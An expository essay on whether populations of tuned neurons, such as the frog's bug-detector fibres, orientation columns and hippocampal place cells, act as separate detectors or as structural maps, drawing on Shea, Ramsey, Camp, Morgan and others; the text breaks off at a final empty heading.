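# Are populations of tuned neurons detectors or maps? Orientation columns, head-direction rings, grid modules and units in artificial networks

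## Tuned neurons, detectors and maps: what is in dispute

Neurons in many parts of the brain respond more strongly to some values of a quantity than to others. A neuron in a cat's visual cortex may fire fast when a vertical bar crosses one patch of the visual field, more slowly when the bar tilts, and hardly at all when it lies flat. Neuroscientists call such a neuron tuned, and they usually find it among many others that favour different tilts, so that the group covers the whole range. Neuroscientists and philosophers dispute whether the group is a collection of separate detectors, each responding to its own condition, or something closer to a map, in which relations among the parts match relations among things in the world and the rest of the brain relies on that match. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, whose units often become tuned during training.

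### What one firing rate leaves open

A tuning curve is a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against the value of some stimulus variable, and the value at its peak is the neuron's preferred value. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, use the orientation of an edge as their standard case and give each neuron a bell-shaped curve. Some invented numbers make the consequences easy to see. Let a neuron have a preferred orientation of 90° (vertical), a top rate of 50 spikes per second and a curve with a standard deviation of 20°. Its mean rate for an edge at orientation $\theta$ is then

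$$r_1 = 50\,c\,e^{-(\theta-90)^2/(2\cdot 20^2)}$$

where $c$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the contrast of the edge. Multiplying a contrast term by an orientation term is a common modelling choice; *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits* does it too.

At full contrast, the neuron fires at 30 spikes per second for an edge at either 70° or 110°, because the curve has two sides. It fires at the same rate for a vertical edge at lower contrast ($c \approx 0.61$). Every orientation between 70° and 110° produces this rate at some contrast, so nothing downstream could recover the tilt from this rate alone, however reliable the neuron is.

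A second neuron with the same curve shifted to 110° changes the situation:

| Edge | First neuron (prefers 90°) | Second neuron (prefers 110°) |
|---|---|---|
| 70°, full contrast | 30 | 7 |
| 110°, full contrast | 30 | 50 |
| 90°, reduced contrast | 30 | 18 |

Dividing one rate by the other cancels the contrast and gives $\theta = 100 + 20\ln(r_2/r_1)$. The two rates together determine the tilt, though neither does alone. This is a small example of a population code, in which the joint activity of neurons with different tuning curves encodes a variable. Two cells would not be enough in practice, because real neurons fire irregularly and orientation wraps round, so that an edge at 180° is the same as an edge at 0°. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* describes a trade-off that also favours large numbers of neurons. A broad curve covers many values but changes slowly from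 one to the next, while a narrow curve separates a few values well, so other cells must cover the rest.

Researchers usually label a neuron by the peak of its tuning curve, which is reasonable because a high rate stands out best from background firing. But *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* cites many studies which found that nearby stimuli are easiest to tell apart on the steep flanks of the curve. The usual measure is Fisher information, which expresses how sharply a response changes with small changes in the stimulus. For a neuron with Poisson firing (spikes that arrive at random around a mean rate $f$), it equals $f'(\theta)^2/f(\theta)$, where $f'$ is the slope. At the peak, the slope is zero, and so is the information. For the first neuron above, the maximum lies about 28° away on either side, so the cell that everyone would label "vertical" contributes most to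 fine judgements about edges near 62° and 118°. Anyone who takes the label as what the neuron represents needs to explain this mismatch.

### Vehicles, contents and the frog's bug detector

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. In a brain, the vehicle might be one neuron's firing rate or a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons.

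The best-known example of a single neuron whose content seems obvious comes from the frog. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues placed a frog before an aluminium hemisphere, moved small objects across its inner surface with magnets, and recorded from fibres running from the eye to the brain. They found four main types of fibre. One type, which they called net convexity detectors, responded to a small dark object moving through the fibre's receptive field (the patch of the visual field that affects it) but not to a straight dark edge. These fibres stayed silent when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was stuck to the photograph so that both moved together. Lettvin and colleagues admitted they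 were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and later writers have mostly called them "bug detectors".

In this dispute, a detector (philosophers also say indicator or receptor) is a state that represents a condition, if it represents anything, because it reliably occurs with that condition and the system uses it for that reason. The frog's convexity fibre looks like a clear case. Bugs make it fire, and researchers usually assume that its firing helps launch the tongue. How its activity relates to that of other fibres seems not to matter.

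Even here the content is less obvious than the nickname suggests. The fibre responds to small dark moving things, and a frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect, so the content could be "bug" or "small dark moving dot". Eliasmith, in *Neurocomputational models*, objects to inferring what a cell represents from what makes it fire. The inference assumes that single neurons carry content, and that a state represents whatever causes it, which would make error impossible. He adds that untested stimuli might drive the same cell. In 1988 the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to repair the idea by adding a history. On his account, a state represents a condition when evolution or learning gave it a role in controlling behaviour because it indicated that condition. The fibre could then represent bugs, since the wiring plausibly evolved because it helped frogs catch them. But applying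 this account requires evidence about use and history, which electrode recordings don't provide. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the same gap for cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where correlation alone leaves open whether an "edge detector" represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

The frog's fibre also has a tuning curve for size, so its response is more graded than its nickname implies. The response grows as the dark object's outline becomes more curved, is strongest when the object is about half as wide as the receptive field, and weakens for moving objects smaller than about 1° of visual angle.

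### Street maps and structural correspondence

A street map works differently. Its vehicles are marks on paper, and their contents are streets and junctions. Someone who knew only which mark stood for which junction would miss most of the map's value. The distances and connections between the marks match those between the junctions, so a visitor can plan a route she has never walked. Artiga (2026) makes this point in *Understanding Structural Representations* with the example of a traveller from Paris to Berlin, who learns how the cities are arranged from the arrangement of dots on a map of Europe.

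The match has a precise form. Take a set of vehicles $v_i$ with a relation $V$ among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation $H$. There is a structural correspondence if some function $f$ assigns each vehicle a thing, leaving no thing in the set out, such that

$$V(v_i, v_j) \iff H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

for every pair. On a north-up map, $V$ could be "lies to the left of" and $H$ "lies to the west of". A structural representation is then a set of vehicles whose structural correspondence with the world the system uses.

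In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves a relation, and an isomorphism is a homomorphism that also pairs things off one to one. Suppose three towns A, B and C run from west to east and a map shows them as three dots from left to right. The mapping preserves the order and pairs each dot with one town, so it is an isomorphism. Now suppose the mapmaker prints A twice, one dot directly above the other. Both dots lie to the left of B's dot and neither lies to the left of the other, so the order is still preserved. Because two dots now stand for one town, the mapping is no longer an isomorphism, but it is still a homomorphism. Homomorphism is the more realistic notion for brains, since many neurons may share a preferred value.

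Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, remarks that a map of the New York subway might share its pattern of connections with some set of neurons in your brain, but nobody would conclude that it is a map of those neurons. This is why the definition includes use by the system, and much depends on what counts as use.

### Why tuned populations are hard to place

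Each neuron in a tuned population looks like one of the frog's fibres, firing when its preferred condition holds, but the population has an order that a set of unrelated detectors would lack. This order appears in activity space, which has one axis per neuron, so that each pattern of activity across the population is a single point. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider two neurons with sinusoidal tuning curves a quarter of a cycle apart. As an edge rotates, the point travels around a circle. With bell-shaped curves and more neurons, the path is a more complicated loop, but similar orientations still produce nearby points.

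Similar stimuli produce similar activity patterns, at least locally. If the tuning curves are so narrow that two well-separated edges excite no cell in common, their patterns are about as far apart as any others, and the distance no longer reflects how different the edges are. Smooth, overlapping tuning curves are enough to order the patterns by similarity, so the order alone doesn't show that the population is a map. As an edge rotates, the patterns would trace the same loop even if the brain treated the cells purely as separate detectors. The open question is whether later processing depends on the loop.

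Order in activity space also differs from order in the tissue. Lettvin and colleagues found that neighbouring fibres in the frog's optic nerve come from unrelated parts of the retina. But in the tectum, the frog's main visual centre, each of the four types of fibre ends in its own layer, each layer forms a continuous map of the retina, and the four maps line up. About three months after they cut the nerve, the fibres had grown back to the right regions and layers. The textbook example of a detector is therefore part of a map in the anatomist's sense. Lettvin and colleagues conjectured, but didn't show, that a tectal cell reaching up through all four layers could use this arrangement to pick out single objects. Artiga notes, about a similar layout in V1, that such an arrangement might exist only because it keeps the wiring short.

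Three populations in the brain have become the standard test cases.

Orientation columns are found in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys, where cells stacked through the thickness of the cortex have nearly the same preferred orientation. Preferred orientation mostly changes in small steps along the surface.

Each head-direction cell fires when an animal faces a particular direction, wherever the animal is. The cells' preferred directions cover the full circle, and in the fruit fly a comparable population is physically arranged in a ring.

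A grid cell fires at many places on the floor of an enclosure, and those places form a regular triangular lattice. A grid module is a group of such cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

### What hangs on the verdict

The philosopher William Ramsey relies most heavily on the difference between detectors and maps. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) he compared talk of representation in much of modern cognitive science to the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, which Copernicus kept even though his own theory no longer needed them. Ramsey's test, which he calls the job description challenge, is whether a state's role as a representation helps to explain how the system works. Internal models that share the structure of what they model pass, but detectors, which he calls receptors, fail because he takes them to be mere triggers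 or causal relays. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap does the same job as the handle of an ordinary tap, and we don't say that the handle represents hands. If Ramsey is right and tuned populations are only collections of detectors, then a large part of neuroscience has been describing relays as representations. Its theories would not be false for that reason, but he says explicitly that they would need redescribing.

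Ramsey, as Morgan reports, also objects to Dretske's repair. Someone can plant a tree where its shadow will fall on the porch in the afternoon, and so exploit the shadow's dependence on the sun without using the shadow to find out where the sun is. Putting a reliable dependence to use is therefore not enough for representation. As Morgan replies, this shows that receptors don't represent merely by being useful and reliable, but Ramsey needs more than that, because some of them may still represent because of something else about their role.

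This is one position among several. Morgan himself thinks the distinction between receptors and structural representations disappears once both notions are stated properly. *Representation Re-construed* keeps the receptor notion but restricts it to systems we regard as organisms, which is another way to exclude taps and thermostats. Artiga accepts that these mechanisms really differ, but doubts that any definition of structural representation will pick out the special, central kind of representation its supporters want. Many scientists use "representation" more loosely than any of these philosophers. Baker and colleagues distinguish three usages: a state may count as a representation because it carries information, because that information is in a form a system could use, or because the system does use it. On the first and loosest usage, every tuned neuron represents something, so Ramsey's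 question doesn't arise.

Where the two views differ in practice, the difference shows most clearly in how they describe error. When a frog snaps at an inedible scrap on a string, an account with representations can describe the fibre's activity as misrepresenting the scrap as a bug, and use that error to explain the snap. On Ramsey's view of receptors, the activity represented nothing, so it could not be false. The scrap simply set off a mechanism that responds to small moving objects.

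## What it takes for relations between neurons to be used

Correspondences like the one between a subway map and some set of neurons are easy to produce. If four neurons are paired off with four monkeys in any way at all, we can define a relation $V$ among the neurons so that one neuron bears $V$ to another exactly when its monkey dominates the other neuron's monkey. $V$ then matches dominance perfectly, by definition. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses this construction to explain why a bare correspondence can't be what gives neurons their content. Nothing in the brain has to respond to $V$, so its match with dominance doesn't explain anything the animal does.

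Shea uses the British survey of India to show what a useful correspondence has beyond a mere correspondence. Before the survey, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping or other, to India's towns and rivers. The surveyors produced a paper map with distances that people could readily notice, and these matched distances on the ground that mattered to the colonial government. Shea's conditions on use describe this difference between the map and the pebbles.

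### Shea's conditions

The conditions apply to systems with what Shea calls task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system brings about reliably from varied starting points, and that natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised. A rat that gets to a feeding spot by several routes, and keeps going there because it found food there before, has reaching that spot as a task function. Suppose that a relation $V$ on the vehicles in such a system corresponds to a relation $H$ on things in the world. When $V$ holds between two vehicles, this represents $H$ holding between the two corresponding things, provided that

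- later processing is systematically sensitive to $V$,
- $H$ and the things it relates are significant to the system, given its task functions, and
- the correspondence explains directly, and not by way of some further relation, how the system performs those functions.

Shea offers these conditions as sufficient for content, but not necessary. On his view, a correlation also gives content when a system exploits it in the right way, so a detector may represent something without belonging to a map.

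Systematic sensitivity means that processing treats $V$ in the same way wherever it holds. If $V$ comes in degrees, such as the delay between two cells' spikes, then delays of one, two and three milliseconds should have effects that change in a regular way. Many features visible under a microscope don't meet this condition. Processing in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, isn't sensitive to the colour of its cells. According to Shea, it isn't sensitive to a cell's position within its layer either, only to the cell's connections. In V1, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the retina, but Shea notes that researchers still debate whether later processing responds to this layout. An orderly arrangement in the tissue, like the frog's four aligned maps, therefore may or may not meet the condition.

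Shea also restricts what can count as $V$. If a readout works as a look-up table, with a separate reaction stored for each neuron, two neurons are "similar" in the sense that they trigger similar reactions, and this similarity might well match something in the world. The psychologist Randy Gallistel accepted correspondences that exist only through such an interpretive code. Shea rejects them because a readout can't use a relation that consists entirely in its own reactions. If such relations counted, arbitrary relations would count again. So any relation proposed for a tuned population must hold between the cells independently of what happens downstream.

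The demand for direct explanation helps settle what neurons represent when several relations in the world match $V$. Suppose some relation among a rat's neurons matched differences in light level between places more closely than it matched the distances between them. Differences in light level could help explain how the rat finds short routes only because they correlate with distance, so the neurons would still represent distance.

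### Alarm calls, bee dances and a car steered by a card

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and listeners respond by looking up, climbing or looking down, respectively. We could order the calls to match how high off the ground each predator is usually found, from eagle to leopard to snake. But a vervet that hears the eagle call responds to that call without comparing it with the leopard call. The monkeys use three separate correlations between calls and predators, but not the order of the calls.

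Honeybees are a harder case because nobody has to invent a relation between their dances. A forager that has found nectar dances in the hive, with more waggles for a greater distance and a different angle for a different direction. But on the standard description, each watching bee flies off in response to a single dance, and no process compares two dances. Shea concludes that bees use the correlation between dances and nectar, but not the correspondence between relations among dances and relations among places.

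Shea's discussion of a toy car shows how much can depend on the mechanism. The philosopher Robert Cummins imagined a driverless car steered by a pin that runs in a slot cut along a card. Wherever the slot shifts to the right, the front wheels turn right. If the bends in the slot match the bends in a track, the car gets through without touching the sides. Cogs on the rear axle pull the card past the pin as the car rolls forward, so movement along the card keeps pace with movement along the track. The car therefore uses spatial relations on the card, together with its earlier position and the distance travelled, to steer correctly at its present position. Shea counts this as an exploited correspondence, provided that reaching the end of the track is a task function and the pin starts in the right place.

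If the car instead detected its location continuously and used that to set the pin, the same card would work as a list of instructions, one for each place. The car would no longer exploit the correspondence between the card's layout and the track's.

A readout can compare neurons without using them as a structural representation, which matters for population codes. When both eyes fix on an object, their lines of sight converge more sharply the closer the object is. In Shea's simplified example, one neuron's firing rate tracks the horizontal angle of the left eye, another's tracks that of the right eye, and the brain uses the difference between the two rates to guide reaching. This difference affects behaviour systematically, but it represents the object's distance. For the pair to be a structural representation, the relation between the neurons would have to represent a relation between the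 two eye directions. Shea treats the case as ordinary hierarchical processing, in which one stage extracts new information from the stage before.

The same reasoning applies to the two orientation-tuned neurons whose firing rates together determined the tilt of an edge. The ratio of those rates gives the tilt of that one edge, not a relation between 90° and 110°. Almost any readout of a population code combines or compares firing rates, so showing that a readout does this isn't enough to show that the population is a map.

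### Organised families of patterns

In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea calls cases like the bee dance organised, a term he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A family of representations is organised when a single rule assigns contents to all its vehicles and gives similar vehicles similar contents. Paul Revere's lanterns were not organised in this sense, because their rule was just a list in which one lantern meant that the British army was coming by land and two meant by sea. If the brightness of a lantern had stood for the size of the army, the signals would have been organised, since a slightly brighter lantern would have meant a slightly larger army.

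| Family of vehicles | Similar vehicles have similar contents, by a common rule | A relation between vehicles itself has content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No | No | Vervet alarm calls |
| Merely organised | Yes | No | Bee dances |
| Structural | Yes | Yes | A street map |

In an organised family, one mechanism can handle every member, whereas a nominal system would need a separate mechanism for each. The family also extends to new cases. Even if no bee had danced for nectar 400 metres away while the system was evolving, the first bee to do so would send the others to roughly the right place. And a small error in the vehicle causes only a small error in content. Shea's main addition to these advantages is that organised families are convenient to compute with. Some neurons fire faster the more objects an animal sees. If a third neuron adds up the rates of two such neurons,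 its rate stands for the total number of objects. The sum comes out right because each rate varies smoothly with number, and no relation between the two input neurons has to represent anything.

Many tuned populations fit this description, since similar stimuli produce nearby points in activity space and each pattern occurs at a different time. If a later stage responds similarly to nearby points, it will handle new tilts well, and small amounts of noise will cause only small errors. Organisation alone is enough to produce these effects, so a researcher who finds a smooth loop in activity space, along with behaviour that generalises well and degrades gradually, has so far shown only that the population is an organised family.

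The relations within a family of activity patterns are used if a process compares one pattern with another. Shea discusses experiments in which people judged how alike various objects were. Each person's judgements were slightly idiosyncratic, and the idiosyncrasies in that person's activity patterns predicted those in the judgements. Shea thinks the brain was probably using the distance between two patterns as a measure of how alike the two objects were. If feedback has trained someone to make such judgements correctly, distance in activity space meets his conditions. The evidence that the brain uses this distance is fairly indirect, though, because activity would also predict judgement if both depended on some other process.

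In a tuned population, an exploited relation could hold between whole patterns of activity, as in these judgements, or between individual cells, as in Shea's main example.

### Place cells and the choice of a route

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Individually, place cells look like detectors. A rat could use the cell for the top right corner to learn that pressing a lever there brings food, without using its relations to other cells. Place cells also don't form an anatomical map, because neighbouring cells in the tissue don't correspond to neighbouring places.

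The relation that matters to Shea is co-activation, in which one place cell's firing tends to set off another's. As the rat explores, cells for nearby places fire in close succession, which plausibly strengthens the connections between them. When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells fire in sequences that no longer depend on where it is. Some of these sequences retrace routes the rat has taken. Others occur just before the rat moves, follow the route it is about to take, and lead to places where it has found or seen food. Shea supposes that the brain runs several sequences towards a goal and picks the quickest. Since cells that activate one another stand for places that are close together, that sequence corresponds to the shortest route.

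If that is right, place cells meet all his conditions. The process treats co-activation of any two cells as one step along a route, distance matters to an animal looking for food, and the rat reaches food efficiently because co-activation matches closeness in space. Place cells also differ from any collection of detectors in how a new cell could come to represent a place. Suppose someone added a cell that responded to no location and wired it into the co-activation structure. According to Shea, the cell would represent a place because of its relations to the other cells, much as an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a spot because of where it lies among the other dots.

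The philosopher Elisabeth Camp doubts that the evidence shows this much. In her review of Shea's book, *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, Camp (2021) agrees that the sequences show that the correspondence matters, but she describes three mechanisms that would use it in quite different ways. An invented example shows how they differ. A rat at A wants food at F, and it has learnt a short route, A–B–F, and a long one, A–C–D–E–F. It has one place cell for each of the six places.

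A list system stores each transition, such as A to B or B to F, as a separate entry. It joins entries into candidate routes, records the number of steps in each as a numeral (here 2 and 4), and picks the route with the smaller numeral.

A replay system runs through sequences of cells from routes the rat has travelled, joining segments where it needs to. A sort of timer measures how long each sequence takes. A–B–F finishes sooner, so the rat takes that route.

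A spreading system activates the cell for A, then every cell that has been co-active with it (B and C), then every cell that has been co-active with those (F and D). It stops spreading as soon as the cell for F comes on. It then switches off, step by step, each cell between A and F that has fewer than two active neighbours. It switches off D first, because E never came on, and then C, because D is now off. Only B remains active between A and F, so the rat heads there.

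All three systems send the rat the same way, and Camp grants that in a sense they are computationally equivalent, but they would break down differently. A list or replay system can miss a route or make a copying error while assembling one, and a spreading system can't. However, a list or replay system ends up with a stable record of each route, which other processes could use. Only the spreading system has holism, the feature that Camp regards as distinctive of maps. If you move one dot on a paper map, you change its distance from every other dot at once, and you can't change just one of those distances. She concludes that Shea's central example is "not yet conclusive".

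In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Author's Reply*, Shea largely agrees with Camp and sorts her cases by his own definition. The list system is not a structural representation, because each entry resembles a small sentence and co-activation matters only as the way the entries got onto the list. He admits that this system would be consistent with much of the replay data he had cited. The replay system is a structural representation, because it uses co-activation and its timing in a uniform way to track how close places are, but he agrees that it doesn't deserve the name "map". The spreading system does deserve it. Shea notes in his book that most models of route finding in the hippocampus describe activity spreading in parallel across the cells, usually outwards from the rewarded place. Camp says that evidence for such a process in rats would support the more map-like reading.

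Recordings of sequences alone therefore can't distinguish a replay system from a list system, since a list system could have built its list from the same sequences. An experimenter could test the difference by slowing the handover from the cell for A to the cell for B, without changing which cells follow which. With a long enough delay, a replay system would start to prefer the other route. A list system would keep its original preference, because it would still count two steps on one route and four on the other.

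### Changing the match and watching the success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, use this kind of intervention to give a general account of what it is to exploit a similarity. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which, roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if, in some background circumstances, changing $X$ and no other variable would change $Y$. They let $X$ be the degree of structural similarity between the vehicle and its target, and $Y$ be how well the system performs the function in question, by any respectable measure. The system exploits the similarity if increasing $X$ increases $Y$ and decreasing $X$ decreases $Y$.

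They expect this to hold only within limits. A map that copied its territory in every detail would take too long to build and consult, and a model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly. Above some level, extra similarity may stop helping or even do harm. If an experimenter sharpened an already good match and saw no improvement, this would not show that the match was unused, so degrading the match is the more informative test.

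They illustrate this with an imagined experiment on place cells. An experimenter puts a rat in a maze it has already learnt and alters the co-activation of its place cells so that the correspondence with the maze gets worse by a known amount. If the rat uses the correspondence, it should get worse at finding the food in proportion to the distortion.

An obvious objection is that the experimenter has only changed some neurons. Why credit the similarity, when the state of the neurons seems to do all the causing? Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the objection runs together two effects, a change in what the rat does and a change in how well it does. Altering the cells will alter which way the rat turns. Whether the new turns are better or worse depends on the maze, and if the maze changed to suit, the rat could do as well as before. On their account, we should expect this:

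| | Original maze | Maze rebuilt to fit the altered cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original co-activation | Finds food well | Finds food badly |
| Altered co-activation | Finds food badly | Finds food well |

You can predict how well the rat will do from how closely the state of its cells matches the maze, but not from the cells or the maze alone. In Woodward's terms, a proper causal relation should be systematic, so that particular values of $X$ go with particular values of $Y$, and stable across a range of background conditions. The similarity between the cells' structure and the maze is related to the rat's success in both of these ways, and the cells' structure by itself is related to it in neither.

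The bottom right cell of the table would matter a great deal in a real experiment, because tampering with place cells might harm a rat in ways that have nothing to do with maps, for instance by making the cells fire erratically. Poor performance in the original maze would then be weak evidence that the rat had relied on the match between its place cells and the maze. Rebuilding the maze wouldn't cure erratic firing, so a recovery in the rebuilt maze would be strong evidence that the rat had relied on the match. The test should also reveal similarities that a device has but doesn't need. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a thermostat could still work if the shapes of its metal strip were scrambled.

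Shea proposes a related test in his book, mainly to decide which of several correspondences a system is using. For each candidate, he asks how much the chance of success would change if the match became more or less accurate. His example is a study in which people learnt to transform one bird silhouette into another that differed in leg and neck length. Distances between patterns of brain activity corresponded to distances in the two-dimensional space of leg and neck length and, less completely, to differences in leg length alone. A more accurate match with leg length would help people somewhat, and a more accurate match with both dimensions would help them more. A more accurate match with overall image size would make almost no difference. The two-dimensional space is therefore the best candidate for what the distances represent. Shea warns that in other cases the test may give no clear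 answer.

### Whether use is enough for content

The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto defend radical enactivism, the view that organisms can sense and respond to their surroundings in many intelligent ways without representing them. In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, they accept that neural activity may resemble some part of the world and that the resemblance may help an animal succeed. But they deny that this shows the activity has content. Activity with content specifies the world as being a certain way and can be accurate or inaccurate about it.

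They give the example of tides. We can infer the moon's position from the sea level, and our inference may be true or false, but the sea itself isn't right or wrong about the moon. They also argue that sensitivity to a mismatch doesn't add content. A machine might have a set of keys, only one of which fits a certain lock. It tries a key, and if it registers resistance because the key won't turn, it tries the next. The machine detects and corrects a poor fit between two shapes, but nothing in it represents the lock.

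The best reply concedes that similarity alone is not enough for content. Shea agrees, and also requires that the correspondence help to explain an outcome that selection, learning or survival has stabilised. The sea's correspondence with the moon plays no such role for the sea. In the rat there is such an outcome, and the accuracy of the correspondence can help to explain whether the rat achieves it. Suppose that the cells for two distant places have come to activate one another, and that the rat sets off on a route that turns out to be long. The mismatch between cells and maze explains the failure, just as a misprinted map explains why a walker got lost. According to Shea, the purpose of content is to explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

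The machine with the keys needs a separate answer. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend a list of conditions that includes a structural correspondence, guidance of action, errors that the system can detect, and use in the absence of the target. The keys fail the last condition, because a key works only in the lock it fits, whereas someone can use a map at home to plan a trip. Shea can't give this answer, because he thinks that states driven entirely by present input can have content too. But he holds that a system may achieve a result robustly without representing anything, and trying keys one after another seems to be a good example.

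Segundo-Ortin and Hutto expect an appeal to history, like Dretske's, and object that it leaves open whether the frog's visual system represents dots, flies or food. Lee and Calder separate this question, why a state is about one thing and not another, from the question of why it is about anything at all. Shea partly answers the first question. He explains the response's persistence by the fact that swallowing something nutritious kept frogs alive. Whether the thing swallowed was small and dark made no difference to survival, so the explanation favours prey over dots. He accepts that some indeterminacy remains and thinks the amount is about right for so simple a system. Anyone who holds that content must pick out its object under one exact description will disagree. This disagreement can wait when we are judging a particular population, because both sides first need to know whether the correspondence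 is used.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto point out that two experiments on place cells in rats do not show planning. In the first, by Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007), rats paused at the last junction of a maze, where a wrong turn meant running about three metres before the next chance of food. While a rat stood still, the cells for places along one arm fired in sequence, and then the cells for places along the other. In the second, by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013), rats searched an arena two metres square and repeatedly returned to a remembered home location. The place-cell sequences just before a journey predicted the path the rat then took. For planning, some other process would have to evaluate the sequences and use the result to choose a route. Johnson and Redish had said this themselves, and it was still unclear how such an evaluation takes place, if it does.

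In his published reply to the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who had raised a similar objection, Shea agrees that there is no conclusive evidence that these sequences cause the rat's choices, though he cites newer work in humans that supports the idea. Rats might instead rely on a successor representation, a store of predictions about which places tend to follow from each place. Shea maintains that this would still be a representation, since the brain would be computing with it to reach a goal. But his claim that co-activation represents closeness requires the brain to use co-activation itself to choose among routes, an assumption he introduces in the book with the words "let's suppose".

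## Whether a collection of detectors already is a map

Shea's conditions distinguish populations whose internal relations play a role in how the system works from populations whose relations play none, so he assumes that a set of detectors can fail them. Morgan rejects this contrast. He argues that anything that satisfies a careful definition of a structural representation also satisfies a careful definition of a detector, and vice versa. If he is right, we can't classify a population as detectors rather than a map, because any working detector is already a very small map. The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro reached much the same conclusion in 2021 with a different argument.

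### From a fuel gauge to an oil light

Both definitions need repairs before anyone can compare them. Correspondences are cheap, so supporters of structural representation have to say which ones count. The most careful statement Morgan finds is Gallistel's, which makes a representation a "functioning homomorphism". A system A in the animal represents a system B in the world if

- A is homomorphic to B,
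- B's causal influence on A sets up and maintains this homomorphism, and
- A feeds into the control of movement, so that it can guide the animal's behaviour towards B.

Causal dependence is also easy to find, since even a shattered window depends on the stone that broke it. Dretske deals with this by appealing to a history of use, and he adds that the success of the resulting movements must depend on the condition. Both accounts now require a causal link to the world and the same sort of use, and Dretske's seems to lack only the homomorphism.

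Morgan argues that a detector is already homomorphic to what it detects. A fruit fly has neurons whose activity varies in proportion to the temperature, so relations among levels of activity match relations among temperatures. The standard theory of measurement treats a match of this kind as a precondition for measuring anything. Morgan extends the argument to detectors with only two states. An oil warning light has fewer states than a fuel gauge, but "on" and "off" still match "too little oil" and "enough", so the light is "just a less discriminating measuring instrument". By the same reasoning, a cell that only signals whether an edge is present would be one too.

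Body clocks illustrate how closely the two accounts agree. Nearly all organisms have a biochemical clock with a period of about 24 hours, which daylight keeps in step with the day. Gallistel and Dretske both count this clock as a representation. The Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, has a leftover clock with a period of 47 hours. It helps regulate the fish's metabolism but doesn't track anything outside the fish that the fish needs to deal with, so it fails both definitions.

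Morgan accepts that some of these homomorphisms are richer than others, but he denies that richness marks the line Ramsey wanted to draw between representing and not representing. This is a good argument against Ramsey, because anyone who thinks two states are too few must say how many are enough. But Gallistel's third condition requires only that the animal use A. An animal could do that without using any relation among A's states, and to judge whether a population is a map, we need to know whether the animal uses those relations.

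### Coarse instruments and unused relations

Nirshberg and Shapiro reach the two-state case through a series of spring scales. Their first spring stretches by 1 cm for every full gram and doesn't move in between. The next needs 2 grams for each centimetre, the one after that 4 grams, and so on. If the step is $k$ grams, a weight of $w$ grams stretches the spring by

$$L_k(w) = \lfloor w/k \rfloor \ \text{cm}$$

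where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Weights of 2 and 3 grams stretch the first spring by 2 cm and 3 cm, but they both stretch the second by 1 cm. The coarser springs lose distinctions, yet none of them gets the order wrong, since $L_k(w_1) < L_k(w_2)$ always implies $w_1 < w_2$. If we let each length stand for a range of weights, longer springs go with heavier ranges without exception.

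The series ends with a spring that stretches only when the load reaches 100 kg, so it acts as a switch. If it has stretched, the probability that the load weighs at least 100 kg is 1, the kind of dependence Dretske required of an indicator. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that indicators are limiting cases of structural representations.

The mathematics is right. The order holds exactly for every spring, so the correspondence never fades out along the series. But the springs differ only in how many states they have, which leaves open how anyone uses those states. A machine that sorts parcels with the finest spring, using a separate bin for each spring length, never compares two lengths, and its bins could stand in any order. A porter who has only the 100 kg switch can tell which of two sacks is heavier if one closes the switch and the other doesn't. He uses a relation between two states of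 the crudest instrument in the series to learn about a relation between two sacks. An instrument's coarseness therefore doesn't determine whether anyone uses the relations among its states.

The same combinations occur in nervous systems. Some crickets have hearing organs that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats, and Artiga imagines a cell there with two states, whose firing rate is 50 times higher when it is on than when it is off. If an injection raised this ratio to 100 and left the cell equally good at signalling ultrasound, the crickets would escape as often as before, so the relation between the two rates does not help explain why the cell is useful. The same may be true of a photoreceptor, although it has many more levels. We could describe it with a list that pairs each firing rate with a light intensity and an effect on later cells. The list would explain why the photoreceptor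 is useful without mentioning how one rate compares with another.

The opposite case would be a coarse relation that the brain does use. According to one hypothesis, the brain keeps track of which features belong to the same object by synchronising the cells that represent them. Kreiter and Singer (1996), whose experiment Artiga describes, recorded from two cells in the visual cortex of an awake macaque. The cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed both receptive fields, but not when two bars did. If later cells respond specially to spikes that arrive together, the brain is using a relation between vehicles, even though the relation has only one content, "same object". The role of this synchrony is still speculative, so the example illustrates what a used relation would look like but is not an established case.

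Nirshberg and Shapiro accept the difference when they discuss vervet alarm calls. They count each call on its own as a structural representation, since it matches the presence of a predator. But they agree with Shea that the three calls together do not form one, because the monkeys don't benefit from any relation between the calls. A population of tuned neurons is also a set of vehicles, so even on their view it isn't a map merely because each cell has its own small homomorphism.

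### What the right key is made of

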